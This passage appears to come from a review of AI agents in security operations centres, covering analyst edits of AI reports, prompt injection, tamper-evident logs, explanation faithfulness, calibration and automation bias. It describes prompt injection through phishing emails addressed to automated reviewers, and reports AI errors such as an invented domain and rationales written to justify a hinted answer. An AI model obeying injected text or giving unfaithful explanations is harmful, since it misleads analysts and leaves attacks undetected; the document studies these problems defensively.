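When analysts changed the verdict, they nearly always made it milder, often for reasons that the agent lacked. Of the 26 uncertain drafts they filed as benign, 15 came from one detection rule, which flags a tunnelling service that gives outside access to a private device. University students use such services all the time. The analysts knew this, but none of the agent's tools could supply that information.

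In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the agent's stated uncertainty before closing the case as benign. Closing the case may often have been right, but the deletion makes the report worse because a later auditor can't tell that the evidence was ambiguous or what resolved it. The analyst should replace the doubt with a reason, such as "students commonly run this service, and this device belongs to a student", so that somebody can find the mistake if the reason is wrong.

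#### Screenshots and adoption

The first version of the agent presented lookup results as text. The text was correct, but analysts would not accept it, and one insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the agent's software open each source's web page and attach a screenshot. The model could produce only text, so it could not have fabricated the image.

Adoption rose after the agent began providing screenshots. Analysts used the agent on hardly any tickets in the first four weeks and on about 48% in the last four. Median text similarity between draft and filed report rose from 50% to 96.7%, but only three of the 108 tickets predate the screenshots, so the similarity figures are very weak evidence of the screenshots' effect. The researchers also changed the model and the default instructions during the study, and analysts had more time to get used to the tool. Still,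 the researchers noticed an obvious change in attitude, and analysts kept at least some of the agent's screenshots in 90% of the later tickets, so they apparently found them useful as evidence.

#### Why reuse does not show accuracy

High reuse can reflect over-reliance as well as good drafts. Reuse also varied with the agent's instructions. Median similarity was 98.2% when analysts had written the instructions themselves and 69.8% with the original default. The analysts' instructions may have made the agent work better for them, or may only have made its drafts closer to what they liked to read.

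The 67% agreement on verdicts also doesn't measure accuracy. The analysts saw the agent's reasoning before reaching their own verdicts, so those verdicts weren't independent, and nobody reinvestigated the tickets without the agent's draft. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the agent, and may have favoured ones they expected it to handle well.

The most important gap is in the 38 benign drafts. Analysts accepted every one, and any attack the agent confidently missed would be among them. With so few tickets, there may have been no such attacks. One analyst's good question exposed the invented domain. Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts remained vigilant, but a single catch doesn't show how often analysts would notice such an error. Their suggestion of having independent analysts redo some of the tickets would be a better test.

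### What analysts corrected in incident summaries

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) asked 18 security analysts at Google to judge AI-written reports. The reports covered 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten each from cloud intrusions, cryptocurrency mining, exposed credentials, malware and phishing. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, summarised each incident from the investigation notes.

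In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the notes for an incident and chose between the AI summary and the one a colleague had written at the time. They preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They often found the AI summaries more complete, but reported missing important details in 35% of comparisons and factual errors in 42%. They criticised the facts in human summaries only 4% of the time.

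Separate entries in the case report for evidence, uncertainty and actions taken, each linked to a record, would have made several of the errors easier to find. One summary implied that the malware never had a chance to run, when its first stage had run. Another included a guess about how a key had leaked. A third claimed that a project's owner was improving security, though the notes didn't mention this.

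The instructions probably caused some of the omissions, since they called for two or three sentences without technical words, code or dates, and analysts complained about missing technical details. The model is also old by 2026 standards. The 35% and 42% still show which mistakes to check for, but they are not estimates of how often a current tool makes them.

In the second experiment, analysts wrote some summaries from scratch and produced 75 others by editing AI drafts. They reported correcting at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts and changed a median of 27% of the text. Editing took an average of 250 seconds, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two analysts who had not taken part then compared the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%) and the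 original in 17.

This is good evidence that a corrected draft can be better than what a SOC already has on file, but weaker evidence that AI made the difference. The people who wrote the originals may have been working under the pressure of a live incident, while the participants had time to revisit a closed case. The summaries that participants wrote from scratch in the same experiment would have been a fairer comparison, but Kramer and colleagues used them to compare times and left them out of the final quality judgement.

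One participant also described a drawback of starting from a draft. While writing the summary, this analyst would step back and check that the investigation had answered the original questions and followed every lead. An analyst who receives a finished report may skip that check. A tool could leave the reason for the final verdict blank so that the analyst has to write at least that part.

### Text that an attacker may have written

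Attackers can try to steer an agent through the emails, logs and web pages it reads. This is called prompt injection, and it works because a language model receives outside text in the same stream as its operator's instructions and may treat that text as an instruction too. For example, a phishing email might include a false statement, addressed to automated reviewers, that the security team has already cleared the message. If the model relies on that statement, the analyst sees a benign verdict with a fluent justification, but may not see the line that caused it.

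Thurner and colleagues left prompt injection off the list of risks they showed to SOC staff because the list covered consequences and prompt injection is an attack method, but participants kept bringing it up.

Current defences reduce the risk but do not remove it. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) describes Sieve, a system in which a language model writes small programs to search logs. Its instructions tell the model to treat sample log lines as examples of a format, not as commands. The paper calls its safeguards "defense-in-depth measures, not guarantees", because a crafted line could still lead the model to write a program that passes the safety checks but returns wrong results. The case report would then contain a wrong result from a query that really ran, and an analyst could catch the error only if the report showed the query. For logs that outsiders can influence, the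 paper suggests having a person review the program before it runs on critical data, or generating the program several times and comparing the results.

A case report should show outside text in quotation marks, with a label stating which field it came from and who could have written it. The software around the model should add the quotation marks and label, because a model that has already followed instructions in the text may omit both. If the text addresses an automated reader, the report should carry a warning at the top. Such text is a sign of an attack, because ordinary senders rarely have a reason to write to a company's security tool.

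Marking the text doesn't stop it from influencing the model, but it lets the analyst judge whether the other evidence supports the verdict. In the FIN-23 case it doesn't, because only the label "nightly-backup" suggests a backup.

### The run log behind the report

A case report includes only part of what the tool did, so the team also needs a run log that stores every query, response and action. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the first four items below. The last two let a reviewer determine what was running and who allowed it to act.

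- The original request, and the channel it came through.
- Every tool call and its full result, in order, including failed and empty ones.
- The model's own account of what it did, marked as generated text.
- A table that links each citation to a stored record.
- The versions of the model, its instructions and its tools.
- Every approval, refusal and action, with the time and outcome.

Without the citation table, a reviewer can mistake a guess for a finding. Yun and colleagues tested this on 64 saved actions by AI agents in a simulated bank. In one action, an agent paid an account whose number appeared in a bill, and gave "in-3" as its basis. The researchers showed two language models the log and asked which record the agent had cited. In 28 cases, the log without the table did not contain enough information to answer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a definite answer in 26 of them and GPT-5.6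 Luna in 21.

Sonnet's answer was correct in 22 of the 26, so a test that scored only correct answers would have given it credit for guessing. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct, supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases and Luna in 21. A simple matching program made no mistakes with or without the table, because it gave no answer when the evidence was missing. A team should therefore check citations with ordinary software rather than a second language model. The experiment covered one simulated environment and no human investigators. The researchers also removed the tables themselves, so the results don't show how often real logs lack them.

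The log should also keep every run on a case. In the university study, analysts restarted 14 of the 108 tickets in a new session, nine of them with different instructions. Restarting is sensible, but if the log keeps only the final run, someone could repeat an investigation until the verdict suits them and the log would not show it.

#### Detecting changes to the log

An attacker who breaks into the SOC, or an employee with something to hide, may try to edit the log. Hash chains make edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different fingerprint. The software computes each entry's hash from the entry together with the previous hash:

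hash of entry n = H(entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

H is the function that computes the fingerprint, or hash. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute the hash of entry 41, and the chain breaks there.

However, someone who controls the whole log can change entry 40 and recompute every later hash, leaving no visible break in the chain. The team can make such a change detectable by regularly sending the latest hash to an outside party, such as a trusted timestamping service, because a rewritten chain will no longer match the outside copy. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires others to trust the operator. The outside party needs only the hash, so the log's contents can remain confidential.

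A hash chain also can't reveal an event that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log detected none of them, while a separate log kept outside the software detected all 28.

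The run log therefore needs to be compared with an independent record, which the systems that the agent uses can supply. The central log store can record each search it receives, and the identity system can record each account that the agent disables. Both should write these records under accounts that the agent can't alter. If the run log for FIN-23 contains six queries but those systems recorded seven, the log is incomplete even if its hash chain is intact.

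The team should keep all these records for as long as a missed attack might take to surface, or longer if the law requires it.

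## Explanations and confidence scores that help analysts find errors

An analyst can check the facts in a case report that cites its records, but must still judge whether the verdict follows from them. A tool can help by giving a confidence score or explaining its reasoning, though some explanations mainly make people more confident rather than helping them find mistakes.

### Four explanations of one alert

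*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes an alert that an AI agent initially got wrong. One employee's mail account had seven successful logins from one internal address within three minutes. The agent called this an attack, with 95% confidence. The activity was harmless and looks like a mail program that keeps reconnecting. The table presents the wrong verdict in four ways, of which the first two follow the agent's output and the last two are hypothetical.

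| Form | Entry for this alert | What it offers the analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | Malicious, 95% | A way to rank the alert, but no reasons to check |
| Written rationale | The logins are too close together for a person and look like a script. Nothing retrieved suggests a harmless cause | Claims to compare with the records |
| Feature attribution | Login frequency raised the score by 81 points; the internal address lowered it by 6 | The inputs that moved the score most |
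| Counterfactual | If the same logins were spread over a day, the verdict would be benign | The change that would alter the verdict |

Checking the login times wouldn't expose the error, because the logins were close together and the agent's mistake was to infer an attack from that. The counterfactual makes the mistake easier to see because it shows that the verdict depends on timing. The analyst can then ask which harmless programs log in that often.

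The attribution figures illustrate SHAP, a common method based on a formula from game theory. SHAP measures how much the score changes when an input is added, then averages that change over every possible order of adding the inputs. Suppose the score is 20% with neither input, 97% with login frequency alone, 10% with the address alone and 95% with both. Login frequency adds 77 points if it comes first and 85 if it comes second, an average of 81. The address subtracts 10 points if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 6. SHAP works best for a classifier with a fixed list of inputs, and less well for an agent that reads free text.

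Attributions are also less objective than they look. In *SoK*, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) compared several attribution methods on security tasks such as malware prediction. The methods often identified different inputs as important, and attackers can manipulate the methods.

### Rajhans's comparison of formats

Rajhans (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four formats: confidence scores, rationales, counterfactuals, and confidence combined with a rationale. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in security each classified 16 simulated alerts, four per format, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. Rationales were two or three sentences long. Some counterfactuals had sliders that let participants change a value and see how the AI's decision shifted. The combined format showed a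 confidence bar and a rationale that participants could open.

| | Confidence | Rationale | Counterfactual | Confidence and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Workload (0–100, self-reported) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

Each column covers 96 decisions, so the combined format led to about 17 more correct decisions than confidence scores alone. It led to only about four more than counterfactuals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals raised workload the most. Participants were fastest with written rationales, but novices tended to trust them too much.

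The experiment had no condition without an explanation, so it can't show that any of these formats is better than a verdict alone. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the AI was right. If it was right 90% of the time, participants would have done better by always agreeing with it. The paper's "trust calibration" scores don't show whether participants trusted the tool at the right times, because they measure only how much participants said they trusted it.

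The sample was small, and the tasks were much quicker than real investigations. Rajhans, who works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, calls the resulting guidelines preliminary. One guideline recommends written rationales as the main format for junior analysts, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that novices were the ones who over-trusted them.

### ContextBuddy and the choice of evidence

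An analyst can also miss a mistake because the evidence is buried among dozens of irrelevant values. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that had learned from simulated analysts which data to show for each alert. Thirteen people classified four network alerts in each of three conditions.

| Condition | Correct | Seconds per alert |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 65.4% | 187 |
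| Only the data ContextBuddy selected | 86.5% | 142 |
| ContextBuddy's selection, with the option to see all data | 65.4% | 183 |

Participants classified 45 of 52 alerts correctly when they saw only the data ContextBuddy selected, compared with 34 when they saw all the data. Seven of the 11 additional correct answers were on false positives, which nobody had classified correctly with all the data.

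Twelve of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system, so they may have needed much more help than a working analyst would. The condition that let participants see all the data always came last, so fatigue may have lowered its score. Participants also seem to have seen explanations in every condition, which makes the study better evidence for selecting relevant data than for explaining a verdict. But an assistant that leaves out the decisive log can hide an attack. A tool could show the most relevant evidence first and list what it left out.

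### When explanations reduce over-reliance

Earlier studies generally found that explanations did not make people less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI, and some found that explanations made them more likely to follow it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) hypothesized that people compare the effort of checking an explanation with the effort of doing the task themselves. In its experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance on hard tasks, where checking saved effort. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when participants could earn a bonus for good work.

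The evidence is still mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) covers 37 studies of AI assistance. Some found that counterfactual explanations led people to spend more time considering a recommendation, while others found that they only added mental work. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute many such contradictions to poorly described tasks and too little testing with the intended users.

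Three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) suggest that how much explanations help depends heavily on the task. In the first, 27 people solved visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the answer, but was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In the second, 100 people in five separate groups solved similar puzzles, and again no explanation format significantly improved on the AI's answer alone.

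Explanations helped much more in the third experiment, where 80 people answered verbal logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its rationale scored 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, the rationale raised the share of people who found the right answer from 27.5% to 47.5%, which is still less than half. This fits the idea that explanations help when they are easy to check, since a reader can compare a verbal argument with the question step by step. But the puzzles and the logic questions also used different AI models, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

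For the mail alert, an analyst can check "seven logins in three minutes" within seconds if the rationale links to the log. Checking "Nothing suggests a harmless cause" takes more work because the analyst may have to repeat the search. Screenshots like those in the university SOC make the first claim easier to check, and a list of the tool's queries helps with the second.

When an agent labels an alert benign, its explanation should also state whether it found evidence of harmless activity or found nothing at all. Tsegai and colleagues tested five agent designs, all built on GPT-4.1, on 1,247 alerts. Four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts for which none of their searches returned a record. One of these four dismissed 98.6% of such alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An agent that reports "no evidence of compromise" may therefore have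 searched in the wrong place.

### Why a rationale may not describe what produced the verdict

An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the verdict. A model's written rationale may be unfaithful even if every fact in it is true. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes one way this happens, called post-hoc reasoning, in which the model writes steps to justify an answer it had already settled on.

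Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by asking a question with and without a hint that suggests an answer. If the hint changes the model's response, a faithful explanation should mention it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. On a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", a model worked backwards from 4 and chose an intermediate value that would produce it.

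These are older models, so the rates may not hold for current ones, but the same thing could happen in a SOC. Suppose an earlier analyst has labelled a ticket "probably a false positive". The tool might return a benign verdict because of that label but give the address's clean reputation as the reason. An analyst who then confirms the reputation would be checking something that had little effect on the verdict.

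Rationales still contain useful information. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, on average, a model's explanations of its own answers helped other models predict its behaviour. However, some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer, so a team shouldn't assume that any particular rationale is faithful.

A more direct test is to change the input and run the tool again. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this method to investigate a mistake by the model Gemma-3-27B, which misstated the range of a short computer function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it. A complete investigation of this kind cost roughly $1–2, so a SOC could afford to test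 a sample of its cases.

The same method can verify counterfactuals. A language model's statement that spreading the logins over a day would change its verdict is only a prediction of its own behaviour. Software can test the prediction by editing the alert, running the tool many times and reporting how often the verdict changes. One run isn't enough, because the model may give different answers to identical input.

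Asking a model to review its own decisions is a poor substitute for these tests. In the experiment by Tsegai and colleagues, one self-reviewing design corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

For some tasks, a team can make part of the explanation faithful by design. In *MARS* (2026), a language model makes claims about a suspected malware file, and fixed rules outside the model calculate a score from each claim's category and severity. Anyone can recalculate the score and see how each claim affected it. The claims may still be wrong, so the analyst has to check them against the file.

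### Testing whether 90% means 90%

A tool is well calibrated if its verdicts at 90% confidence prove right 90% of the time. Two models can report similar confidence but differ widely in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models 102 chart-reading tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right on 97.1% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% but was right on only 84.3%. A model that is well calibrated on charts may not be well calibrated on security alerts, so the team needs to test the tool on the team's own cases.

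Suppose the team randomly selects 200 verdicts that the tool gave at 90% confidence, including closed cases. Analysts investigate each case and decide before seeing the tool's verdict. They find that 150 verdicts, or 75%, were right. The tool made 50 mistakes, while its stated confidence implied 20. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 69% to 80%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the difference. With only 15 right out of 20, the interval would run from just over 50% to nearly 90%.

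The team should also separate the results by verdict. The 200 cases might look like this:

| Verdict at 90% confidence | Cases | Right | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 70 | 21 | 30% |
| Benign | 130 | 129 | About 99% |
| Total | 200 | 150 | 75% |

A confidence score of 75% is far too high when the tool reports an attack and too low when it reports harmless activity. But even 99% accuracy may be too low for closing alerts, because attacks are so rare that a tool that labeled every alert harmless could be right more often.

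### What to change after the test

The display should replace "90%" with the measured result, such as "21 of the last 70 malicious verdicts at this level were right". The team should also revise any permission that relied on the stated score. With the costs used earlier, the tool needed a probability of at least 67% to isolate the payment server without approval. The measured 30% is below that threshold, so a person must approve the action. The threshold for isolating a single laptop was only 2.4%, so the tool can keep that permission.

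For now, the team should also have people review benign verdicts before closing the alerts. At $20,000 per missed attack, one miss in 130 benign verdicts is an expected loss of about $154 per closed alert, more than the $75 cost of a review. The team should also test more benign verdicts, because one missed attack is too few to estimate the miss rate reliably.

With results at several confidence levels, the team can correct the whole scale. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) use two standard methods for this in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from stated scores to observed rates, while isotonic regression fits steps that never go down. The team should then check the corrected scores on new cases. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their system in a simulation without human participants, so it is unclear whether analysts make better decisions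 when they see corrected scores.

Correcting confidence scores doesn't help if the tool gives right and wrong verdicts the same score. A tool that reports 75% for every alert and is right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but an analyst can't use its score to decide which verdicts to check first. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on identifying an author's age and found that stated confidence gave no useful sign of correctness for five of them. A SOC that finds the same pattern in its own tool should remove the score from the display and choose cases for review in another way, such as by the value of the affected system.

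The team needs to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that newer models were not always better calibrated and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Until the team has tested the new version, the display should not show a percentage.

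## Reviewing the tool's verdicts without deferring to them

Well-cited evidence and tested confidence scores help only if the analyst is willing to disagree with the verdict. The most direct evidence on whether analysts do is a randomised trial of an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the attacks it had called harmless, while analysts without the agent missed 17% of those attacks.

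### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

Employees often report emails they suspect are phishing, or attempts to trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Most of the reported emails are harmless, but an analyst still has to check them. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested whether Microsoft's agent for this task helps. Bono works for Microsoft.

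The trial randomly divided 167 professional security analysts into three groups.

| Group | Analysts | Order of emails | Information about the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | None |
| Aware | 56 | Emails the agent flagged came first | Verdict, short rationale and accuracy |
| Blind | 59 | Emails the agent flagged came first | None |

Each analyst classified 25 emails as malicious or not, with access to screenshots, lists of links and attachments. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Experts had judged 11 of the 93 malicious. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and analysts earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email.

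The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to plant errors. To create a missed attack, he changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached a rationale that suited a similar harmless email. Each analyst's queue contained one missed attack, one false alarm, and 23 emails with correct verdicts (four attacks and 19 harmless emails). The agent's precision and recall were therefore both 80%, close to Microsoft's internal measurements on large samples. The aware group's instructions stated that about 80% of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.

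The table shows how often analysts' answers matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts, so its matches are coincidental.

| Agent's verdict | Aware | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | Not significant |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% | Not significant |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% | Significant |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% | Significant |

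Each analyst saw only one planted attack that the tool had missed, so about 26 of the 56 aware analysts missed theirs, compared with about 9 of the 52 controls. The verdict may not explain the whole gap. The aware group always saw the planted attack after the five flagged emails, when they may have been tired or expected only harmless emails, whereas the controls saw it at a random point. The blind group saw the emails in the same order without the verdicts, so its results could have separated the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report how many planted attacks that group missed.

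Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. They weren't significantly worse than the controls on its false alarms, and they spent 53% more time on malicious emails. But each analyst saw only one false alarm, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. With groups of this size, a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 13 percentage points better than the controls to 25 points worse.

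#### The productivity gains

Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, assuming that they review only the emails it flags, that it makes no mistakes, and that about 12% of emails are malicious. With the planted errors and 20% malicious emails, the gain falls to 3.1 times. Roughly four-fifths of the gain comes from removing emails the agent judges harmless from the queue, and the rest from showing analysts its verdicts and rationales.

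The paper also reports a 77% improvement in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. This result depends on the agent catching all 11 malicious emails, which is weak evidence that it catches every attack. An agent that catches only 76% of attacks would still catch all 11 about one time in 20. The improvement is 48% with the planted errors.

Even a large improvement in F1 can hide a loss of recall. With the planted errors, analysts who reviewed only flagged emails would catch 70% of attacks on average, compared with 79% for the controls. After adjustment for experience, the gap narrowed to four percentage points and was not statistically significant, so the paper concludes that the agent improves productivity without reducing protection. But a non-significant gap doesn't prove there is no loss, and four points is more than the three-point margin the paper gives as an example of acceptable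 change.

### Should analysts see emails the agent judged harmless?

Microsoft's product closes emails it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst. Bono supports this because analysts who see its verdict will probably agree with it, so reviewing these emails takes time and offers little protection.

This argument can be tested with the trial's figures. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 120 of which are malicious, and the agent has 80% precision and 80% recall. It flags 96 attacks and 24 harmless emails. It judges the other 880 emails harmless, including 24 attacks. The table applies the trial's error rates to these 880 emails.

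| Review of the 880 emails | Attacks that pass, of 24 | Harmless emails flagged, of 856 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 0 |
| Analysts see the verdict | About 11 | About 120 |
| Analysts perform like the control group | About 4 | About 300 |

The paper gives average times of 50.5 seconds per email for the aware group and 56.9 for the controls, which would mean 12 to 14 hours for all 880. This is probably too low because the paper's units are inconsistent. It also lists 2.8 seconds for a malicious email and 1.8 for a harmless one in the aware group, which cannot average 50.5. The numbers fit if they are minutes and 50.5 is the total for 25 emails, since five malicious and 20 harmless emails would then take 50 minutes. If so, reviewing the 880 emails takes about 26 hours with visible verdicts and 35 hours without them.

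The best argument for skipping the review is that analysts' time is more productive elsewhere. Using the longer review times, reviewing the 120 flagged emails takes about five hours and finds about 84 attacks, or 16 per hour. Reviewing the other 880 with visible verdicts finds one attack every two hours. A team that hasn't finished its flagged emails should start with those. The benefit of the second review also shrinks as the agent improves, with only six attacks left to find at 95% recall.

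Once analysts have reviewed the flagged emails, however, the case for reviewing the rest with visible verdicts is better than Bono suggests. Analysts in the trial deferred too often, but they still caught more than half of the planted attacks. At that rate, the review in the example stops 13 attacks in 26 hours. At the $60 an hour used earlier, each attack stopped costs about $120, plus the time spent on false alarms. Ignoring that extra time, the review pays for itself if at least one in 165 of the stopped attacks would otherwise have led to a $20,000 loss.

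Hiding the verdicts might stop another seven attacks, but it takes nine more hours and produces about 180 more false alarms. If each takes ten minutes to resolve, that adds another 30 hours. The extra work is hard to justify for every email, but may be worth it for those sent to finance staff or system administrators, whose accounts are especially valuable to an attacker.

### Why reviewers miss rare attacks

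The control group caught more of the planted attacks partly because it was quicker to call any email malicious. It flagged 35% of the harmless emails that the agent had judged correctly, compared with 14% in the aware group. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to distinguish two kinds of case from their willingness to raise an alarm. Its measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of attacks flagged) − z(share of harmless emails flagged)

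where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the controls, d′ is z(0.83) − z(0.35), or about 1.34. For the aware group, it is z(0.54) − z(0.14), or about 1.18. These are rough estimates from group averages, but they suggest that analysts who saw the verdicts were almost as good at telling attacks from harmless emails. They mainly wanted more evidence before contradicting the agent.

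Some of this caution was reasonable, since the instructions said that 95% of harmless verdicts were correct. When attacks are rare, an ambiguous email is more likely to be harmless, so a sensible reviewer demands stronger evidence before flagging it. As a result, the reviewer misses more attacks, even though they are no less skilled.

The trial's scoring rules can show the size of this effect. An attack is worth four points and a harmless email one, so an analyst scores the most by flagging any email with at least a 20% chance of being an attack. The table shows the results for an analyst with a d′ of 1.34, assuming that suspicion follows a bell curve for each kind of email and that the analyst knows the base rate.

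| Base rate of attacks | Attacks missed | Harmless emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 25% |
| 5% | 69% | 3% |
| 2.7% | 83% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 99% | Under 0.1% |

One in 20 of the emails judged harmless in the trial was an attack, as in the 5% row. The aware group missed 46% of these attacks. Missing 69% would have earned the most points, so by that standard these analysts did not defer too much. The scoring is a poor guide for a SOC, though, because a missed attack can be far more than four times as harmful as a false alarm.

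Telling analysts to be more suspicious also makes them flag more harmless emails. At the 2.7% base rate, if the same analyst treated a missed attack as 200 times as bad as a false alarm, they would miss only about 3% of attacks but flag almost three-quarters of the harmless emails. It is better to give analysts evidence that makes attacks easier to recognise, which increases d′ itself.

Reviewers may also miss more attacks when attacks are rare, because they become complacent or forget what an attack looks like. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect and have observed it in visual searches such as baggage screening. The phishing trial can't measure it because every queue had the same share of attacks. But in the example of 1,000 emails, only 2.7% of those judged harmless are attacks, compared with 5% in the trial, so more than the estimated 11 attacks may get through. Adding test attacks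 to the queue makes attacks less rare and shows how many the reviewers catch.

### What practitioners blame for over-reliance

Thurner and colleagues asked their 25 SOC interviewees to rate five risks of using language models. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview. A few interviewees admitted that they didn't always check a model's output themselves. The paper groups their explanations into seven factors.

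| Factor | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less trust automated suggestions more |
| Familiarisation | Constant use weakens the ability to check independently |
| Normalisation | As trust grows, people gradually stop questioning the output |
| Time pressure | Accepting the output saves time |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less capacity for critical evaluation |
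| Presentation | A wrong explanation can still be coherent |
| Identification | Analysts feel less accountable for a decision they share with the tool |

One SOC manager described how normalisation happens. The tool works well in daily use, so someone skips a review because it's easier, then skips another. Eventually the model makes more of the decisions, though nobody decided to stop reviewing or noticed the change. Supervisors might detect this shift by comparing how long analysts spend on each case from month to month.

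Some interviewees also said that only experts can reliably find errors in a model's output, which conflicts with the common view that these models help junior staff most. If both are right, the people who use the tool most are the least able to check it, so a junior analyst's approval shouldn't be the only check on a serious case.

These are the interviewees' opinions, and they did not always do what they recommended. Nearly all mentioned retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model looks up relevant documents before answering, as a way to reduce errors, but only one reported using it.

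*Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2024) reviews research on SOC automation to find features of automated tools that might reduce both problems. The companion paper, *Humans and Automation*, recommends more automation for well-defined processes and for less severe, well-understood threats, with analysts in charge of ambiguous ones. It also warns of the opposite problem, in which analysts underuse a tool that works well.

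*The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers* (2024), by the same two researchers, lists four conditions for adopting automation safely: choosing suitable tasks, choosing suitable processes, appraising the tool's performance and training analysts to use it. The advice is sensible, but the list doesn't include estimates of how many errors each condition would prevent. The phishing trial gives some reason for caution about appraisal, because the aware analysts knew the agent's accuracy and still missed 46% of the planted attacks.

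### Automation bias among doctors and soldiers

In other fields, automation bias ranges from weak to strong, even among experts. Ziadeh and Knoche found conflicting results on whether experts showed any automation bias in studies where an AI suggested one answer for a person to accept or reject. Researchers also count errors differently, which makes the results harder to compare.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert who had been right alone adopted a wrong AI estimate. This is in line with an earlier review, which found rates of 6–11% across several medical specialties.

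The 7% counts only correct answers that became wrong, whereas the 46% in the phishing trial includes attacks that analysts would have missed anyway, so the two aren't directly comparable. The 29-point gap between the aware and control groups is a fairer comparison, and it is still much larger than the 7%. One possible reason is that the phishing agent gave a plausible written rationale with each wrong verdict.

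The pathology experiment also bears on two of the factors that SOC staff blamed. More experienced experts relied less on the AI, as the interviewees would expect. Under time pressure, the experts relied on it more, and wrong advice led to larger errors, though it didn't overturn correct estimates more often. Larger errors have no obvious equivalent when the only choice is between malicious and harmless. Rosbach and colleagues also note that other studies disagree on whether time pressure increases reliance.

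Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. On the easier tasks with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%. Only about half of the advice was wrong, so the rates when the AI was wrong were roughly 8% and 18%.

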